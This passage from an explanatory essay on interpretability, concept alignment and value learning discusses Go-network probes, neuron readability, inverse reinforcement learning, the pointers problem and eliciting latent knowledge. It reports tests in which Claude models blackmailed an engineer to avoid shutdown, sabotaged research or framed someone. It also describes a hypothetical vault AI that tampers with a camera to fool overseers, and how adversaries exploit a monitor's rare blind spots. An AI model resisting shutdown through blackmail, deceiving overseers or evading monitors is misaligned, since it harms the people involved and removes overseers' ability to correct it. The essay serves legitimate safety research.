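| All | 100,000 | 98,911 | 98.9% |

A probe that got every ring right would score 99.0% overall, so fixing the fault would raise the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In general, the average accuracy is

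(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*,

where *r* is the share of rings, *a* is the accuracy on ordinary groups and *b* is the accuracy on rings. When *r* is 0.001, *b* hardly affects the result. A random test set of 1,000 groups would have a 37% chance of containing no rings at all. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can change *r*. If half the groups were rings, the probe's accuracy would fall to 54.5%.

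Suppose a second monitor computes each group's fate from the stones alone, with 95% accuracy on both types. Its average accuracy would be almost four percentage points lower than the probe's, so operators who compared averages would reject it. Yet it would classify 95 of the 100 rings correctly, compared with 10 for the probe.

In these cases the probe correctly shows that the network treats the ring as safe, even though the ring is not safe on the board. Operators could therefore use both monitors and look closely at any group on which they disagree. Retraining the probe on labelled rings might make it more accurate about the board, but it could then be reading information that is in the network but doesn't affect its play. One way to check is to strengthen the probe's direction in the activations and see whether the network starts to neglect groups that it would otherwise defend. Similarly,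 Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property only if an intervention can make the network treat an input as having that property when it doesn't.

Reporting accuracy separately for each type of group would expose the fault only if someone had already thought to count rings as a type. Researchers could search for a monitor's weaknesses by training an adversary against it, as they did with KataGo.

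### Whether stronger networks are easier to read

Some researchers expect networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improve. The best-known version of this idea is a curve drawn for a talk in about 2017 by Chris Olah, who by 2019 was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how interpretability changes along the curve as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Even stronger networks have crisp concepts like those people use, and interpretability peaks at around human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

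The evidence for the rising part of the curve, where stronger networks are easier to interpret, comes mainly from image networks. Olah found InceptionV1, from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, from 2012. In a later comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah calls the curve a vague intuition and the observations behind it unsystematic. Weaker networks might be harder to interpret because they fit accidents of their training data, or because they store more concepts per neuron. The pattern might also be specific to vision. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that it holds for language models, since the smallest ones are fairly easy to understand.

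Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the rise continues after InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet. They picked 84 units at random from each of nine networks, which avoids selective labelling. More than 1,900 people saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although several were far more accurate. People did much worse when the two new images were less extreme. The study did not include AlexNet, so it doesn't show whether there was an earlier rise.

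*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) offers another explanation for the confused concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had studied InceptionV1 with Olah and found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design, and could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car instead of several. If this explanation is right, the confusion came more from poor design than from lack of capacity. That would be good news for interpretability, but it would remove a reason to expect further gains in interpretability from making networks stronger.

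Daniel Filan raises a different objection in a comment reviewing Hubinger's post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Filan points out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the wiring of a brain. Filan also notes that Go players had learned a lot from programs' moves but, as far as Filan knew, nothing from looking inside the programs. The later grandmaster study did extract ideas from AlphaZero's activations, though it taught those ideas through example moves.

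### Beyond human level

Olah could only speculate about where AlphaGo Zero belongs on the curve, but thought it must have concepts that Go players lack. Olah hoped that people could still understand these concepts with effort, and expected the effort to grow as systems became stronger. On this view, the curve starts to slope downward when systems use concepts that people can learn, but only slowly.

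There is some evidence that image-recognition networks become less like the brain once they pass a certain accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. As networks became more accurate, they predicted the neurons' responses better until they reached about 70% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, and then the predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, matched the neurons only about as well as a network from 2019. The match between AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's score for threats rose and fell in a similar way.

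But greater accuracy doesn't have to cause this decline. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people use, the networks also became better at predicting the monkey neurons' responses.

People can understand a network even when it uses different concepts from theirs. Linsley and colleagues report that some networks recognise objects partly by watermarks and backgrounds. People rarely rely on these, but they understand the method as soon as someone points it out. Conversely, Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's were no easier to interpret.

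Hubinger suggests that systems may become harder to interpret beyond human level only because people interpret them unaided, and that people with help from AI systems might keep up. An AI assistant could find and explain concepts that people can learn faster than they could find them alone. But if people could not understand a concept even with help, they would have to trust the assistant's account of it, and could check that account only by its effects.

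### Giving up human concepts as the target

Another response is to study networks without starting from human concepts. Sparse autoencoders seem to do this because they find features without human labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method is free of human theory. A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and correspond to directions in the activations, and researchers chose these assumptions partly because they make the results easier for people to read. The explanation also has to make sense to a human reader.

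Researchers can also give up on complete explanations and judge methods by their practical results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to break networks down into understandable parts. It still looks for human-readable content where that helps, because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking".

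A monitor judged by its results can be useful even if nobody can name what it detects. But the Go probe would also do very well on ordinary games, so tests need to include rare and deliberately difficult cases. People also still need their own concepts, such as "dead group", to decide which results count as failures.

### From games to language models

McGrath and colleagues expected that if human concepts appeared in AlphaZero, they would probably appear in other networks too. Language models can also learn human concepts from their training data, because the concepts people used when writing a text help to predict it. Finding human concepts in a language model is therefore weaker evidence for convergence, as it is in chess networks trained to imitate people, but the shared concepts are just as useful to someone who needs to understand the model.

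Language models also have a vocabulary, while a chess network outputs only moves and an evaluation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The lens translates a middle layer's activations into words by estimating how small changes in those activations would affect the model's later output, averaged over many passages. The new version discards parts of the average that give poor translations, filters out spurious words, and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. A concept with no word would be harder to read this way, and a familiar word might hide a difference between the model's concept and ours.

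Some evidence also suggests that people can describe a language model's individual neurons. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. However, in a newsroomamerica.com report (2026) on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

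*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer test. The researchers used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. Given these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored.

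Random text is an easy comparison, though. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. Anyone who used it to detect mentions of Colorado would usually be right, and could easily miss the response to tornadoes if they checked only how well the neuron worked on average.

An explanation made up of readable neurons may still be too long to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 language models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a short description, a complete account of a single prediction would become much longer as models grew.

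Language models may also become more like AlphaZero. After a model is trained on human text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, whether or not the reasoning looks human. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so readers can learn less from its text about how it reached an answer. Researchers could describe a model's neurons before and after reinforcement learning, then test how well people can predict when each neuron is active using the descriptions. If the neurons that contribute most to new skills became harder to predict, training on human text would not have been enough to keep the model's concepts familiar.

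## What differing concepts mean for value learning

People use human concepts, such as harm, consent and fairness, to state most of what they want from an AI system. In value learning, a system has to infer what people want from their behaviour, judgments or descriptions. If it sorts situations differently from the people it learns from, it may fit every example they give and still learn something other than what they want.

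Suppose a company wants an assistant to share customers' data only with their consent, and trains it on 10,000 labelled cases. Every customer who consented had ticked a box, and no one else had. The assistant could learn the concept of consent, or it could learn to look for a ticked box. The two rules give different answers when a customer ticks the box by mistake or under pressure, but the training cases include no such customer, so more cases of the same kind would not help the assistant learn the right rule.

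### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. In one example, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and thinks the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult may both want equal shares, but they will disagree about whether these shares are equal.

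Using the same words doesn't guarantee that people and systems share concepts either. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "stage in a rabbit's life", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. Rane and colleagues conclude that a system can use a word fluently without meaning what people mean by it. They want systems to connect words to sight, touch and other senses, and to clear up misunderstandings through interaction, as people do. They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system towards the kinds of output people rank highly, operates on behaviour, and that its effect on the underlying concepts is unknown.

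Shared concepts may not be a strict prerequisite. If the adult let the child choose a glass, the child would happily take the tall one, and the adult would know that the shares were equal. But this works because each can look after their own interests. A system that chose on the child's behalf would have to decide whether the child wants more juice or a taller glass.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

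Reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a score for outcomes, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*),

where ζ is the observed behaviour and *R* is a possible reward. To calculate *P*(ζ | *R*), the standard method assumes that the person plans well, apart from some random mistakes, and sees the situation as it really is.

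In an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues examine what happens when people don't see the situation as it is. Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach only through an unlocked building, but she treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant.

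An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads an observer. On the first of three trips, Alice can reach the bakery by the street and goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. The observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and assumes that someone who sees both options picks the preferred one 90% of the time.

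| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings uses only the first two rows and becomes 90% sure she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to know or not know uses all four rows and becomes 83% sure she prefers the bakery. Even a 10% initial chance that she doesn't know would put the bakery slightly ahead, at 54%.

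If the bakery had been in a closed courtyard on all three trips, Alice would have gone to the restaurant every time. The first observer would be 99.9% sure that she prefers it, and the second would be only 63% sure. Allowing for how Alice sees the city can't always reveal her preference, but it makes an observer less likely to be wrongly confident about it.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't realise that they could pass through gaps in the obstacles. When a walker's preferred goal was usually out of reach without the gaps, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. A method that also inferred how the walker saw the maze inferred the right one.

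They also give an upper limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the person's view of the task:

γ |*R*|max *D* / (1 − γ)².

Here |*R*|max is the largest possible reward, *D* measures the biggest difference between what an action does and what the person expects it to do, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises γ / (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. A small misunderstanding can therefore lose a lot of reward when distant consequences matter, although the formula doesn't show how often this happens.

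People did well at the same task. When 100 participants watched the walkers' paths, 98% or 99% inferred the right preference in each of the three easier cases, and 70% did in the hard one. But the instructions had told them that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the study doesn't show that people would think of this unprompted. The researchers had also built that possibility into their own method, and they acknowledge that outside a maze a person might overlook countless things.

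An observer with AlphaZero's understanding of chess could make this mistake about a grandmaster. If it assumed the grandmaster in the bishop puzzle saw everything AlphaZero saw, it would take the move to e3 as evidence that the grandmaster wanted something other than to win.

### The pointers problem

Alice and the observer at least both have the concept of a bakery. John Wentworth, who also set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, asks in *The Pointers Problem* how an AI system can serve people's values when those values refer to things in people's own models of the world.

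Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures don't reveal it, the person ranks that world about as high as a similar world without a genocide. If one picture shows a news broadcast about mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI may learn from these rankings that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one.

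The person cares about what happens to the victims, but the rankings depend only on the person's estimate of it. What happens to the victims is a latent variable, something people infer from what they observe and can get wrong. Ranking the AI's possible actions instead wouldn't solve this, because people can't foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not fit their concepts, as genetic engineering might not have fitted those of a premodern thinker. People also care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their behaviour can't show how much they care. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of people's values from such a limited sample the "value generalization problem".

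Wentworth's second example shows why it is hard to define what it means for an AI to aim for what people value instead of their estimate of it. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts that person's model of the world, its predictions will be wrong, but if it keeps its own model, nothing in the model corresponds to a ghost. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the things people care about, and what makes such a correspondence correct.

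An approximate match between a system's concepts and human ones may not be good enough. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. A system that searches for the options people would rate highest may find ones that only look good. The adversary trained against KataGo found that program's weaknesses through a similar search.

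### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI's model may also contain the fact people care about without the AI reporting it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI controls the equipment that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show under each plan it considers, then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. That plan might keep the diamond safe, or it might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

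To predict the video after tampering, the AI must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an added part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They describe two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator converts the AI's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

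| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Stolen | Safe |

People can label only the first two situations correctly, and the reporters give the same answers in those situations. Someone could stage a theft and label it using inside knowledge, but this covers only tricks that people can think of. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more tricks, but the vault's AI might still gain knowledge faster than people could.

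Training might favour the direct translator because it is simpler. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary gets more complicated as the AI's concepts move further from people's. If the AI represents the room as atoms or fields, finding the diamond could take more work than simulating a person. The translator should be easier to learn if linear probes can read "diamond" from the AI, the way they can read simple chess concepts from AlphaZero.

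The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, held a contest for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and the camera is hacked in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters that give different answers. But a reporter's answers might also differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

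ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether that reason still applies in a new case. This doesn't require translating "diamond", but an unusual reason could be harmless. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a broader hope of estimating a model's chance of catastrophic failure from the structure it learns, without needing an example of one. Someone would still have to define "catastrophic failure" in terms that the estimate can use.

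The pointers problem and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge can occur separately. In the vault example, "diamond" plainly refers to something, and the difficulty is getting an honest report about it. In the ghost example, the word refers to nothing, so even an honest reporter has nothing to report. The problems overlap when the AI represents the diamond in an unfamiliar form, because the reporter must find that representation before it can report on the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this part "ontology identification" and were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

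### Natural abstractions, human text and feedback

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, an AI will learn many of the concepts that human values refer to. Wentworth gives the example of trees, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. "Person" and "injury" may be natural in the same way, but "consent" is less promising because it depends on law, custom and what someone understood. Even a concept that training strongly rewards can fail in situations that training hardly covers. For example, KataGo misjudges whether groups of stones are alive when they form large rings.

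Language models can also learn human concepts from text in which people discuss consent given by mistake, under pressure or by children, so they are less likely than the company's assistant to confuse consent with a ticked box. Some of the failures that Rane and colleagues cite come from systems without this advantage, such as an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

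A person and an AI can use the same words but mean different things. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a person asking an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The person imagines bold shapes and less text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. People misunderstand each other in the same way, so this doesn't show that the AI's concepts are alien. The person can also see the poster and explain what is wrong with it, whereas nobody could correct the SmartVault this way after undetectable tampering. Learning from text doesn't remove that problem, because a model that has learned how people use the word "safe" is also well equipped to become a human simulator.

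AlphaZero learned to play well from results alone, so a system may not need human concepts if it gets feedback on outcomes. But the rules gave the correct result for every game, including games that nobody understood, whereas people who rate an AI's actions can penalise only the harm they notice. They also can't rate situations that never come up in training, so safety there depends on how far the trained behaviour carries over.

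### How far trained values carry over

Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* and tried several kinds of further training. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted on its own and could pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

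| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with a twenty-eighth of the data. The advice was less like the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

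Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Other training carried over better. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining*, another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, likewise found that teaching a model the content of its specification helps later alignment training generalise. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes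 poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Failures like these can have causes other than differing concepts. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover acting independently with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs.

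Two of their observations support this kind of explanation. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, then put its assigned goal first, so it had the concept but gave it too little weight. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and a change of name shouldn't affect what a model understands by sabotage.

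The success of training with reasons is harder to interpret. Explanations might teach a model what makes blackmail wrong, or they might make it more likely to act on a concept it already has. Researchers could try to tell which by asking the model to judge another AI's behaviour in the same dilemma. If it condemns blackmail there but still commits it when acting, it isn't missing the concept. If its judgements also differ from people's, its concept may be wrong. But the model might only be predicting what people would say, so researchers would also have to alter its internal representation of the concept and see whether its actions change.

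### Goals in chess and goals in life

The rules of chess set the goal, so AlphaZero never has to infer from people's behaviour what they want. Concepts such as king safety matter only as means to a better result. Game studies therefore don't test value concepts directly. Even if AlphaZero's concepts matched a grandmaster's perfectly, that would not show that an AI system will share people's concept of a fair deal.

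A chess program that misjudges king safety loses games, and training on those games can correct the mistake. Training corrects misjudgments about consent less reliably, because the system gets a lower score only if someone notices the mistake.

Researchers could still use games to test whether differing concepts lead to wrong conclusions about goals, because people don't always play to win. A tournament leader may be content with a draw, and a parent may let a child win. Researchers could give players secret goals like these and ask two observers to infer them from the moves. One observer would use AlphaZero's evaluations, and the other would use Maia-3, which models how people choose moves. If the observer using AlphaZero's evaluations did worse, but improved after allowing for what the players had overlooked, it would have made the same mistake as Alice's first observer.
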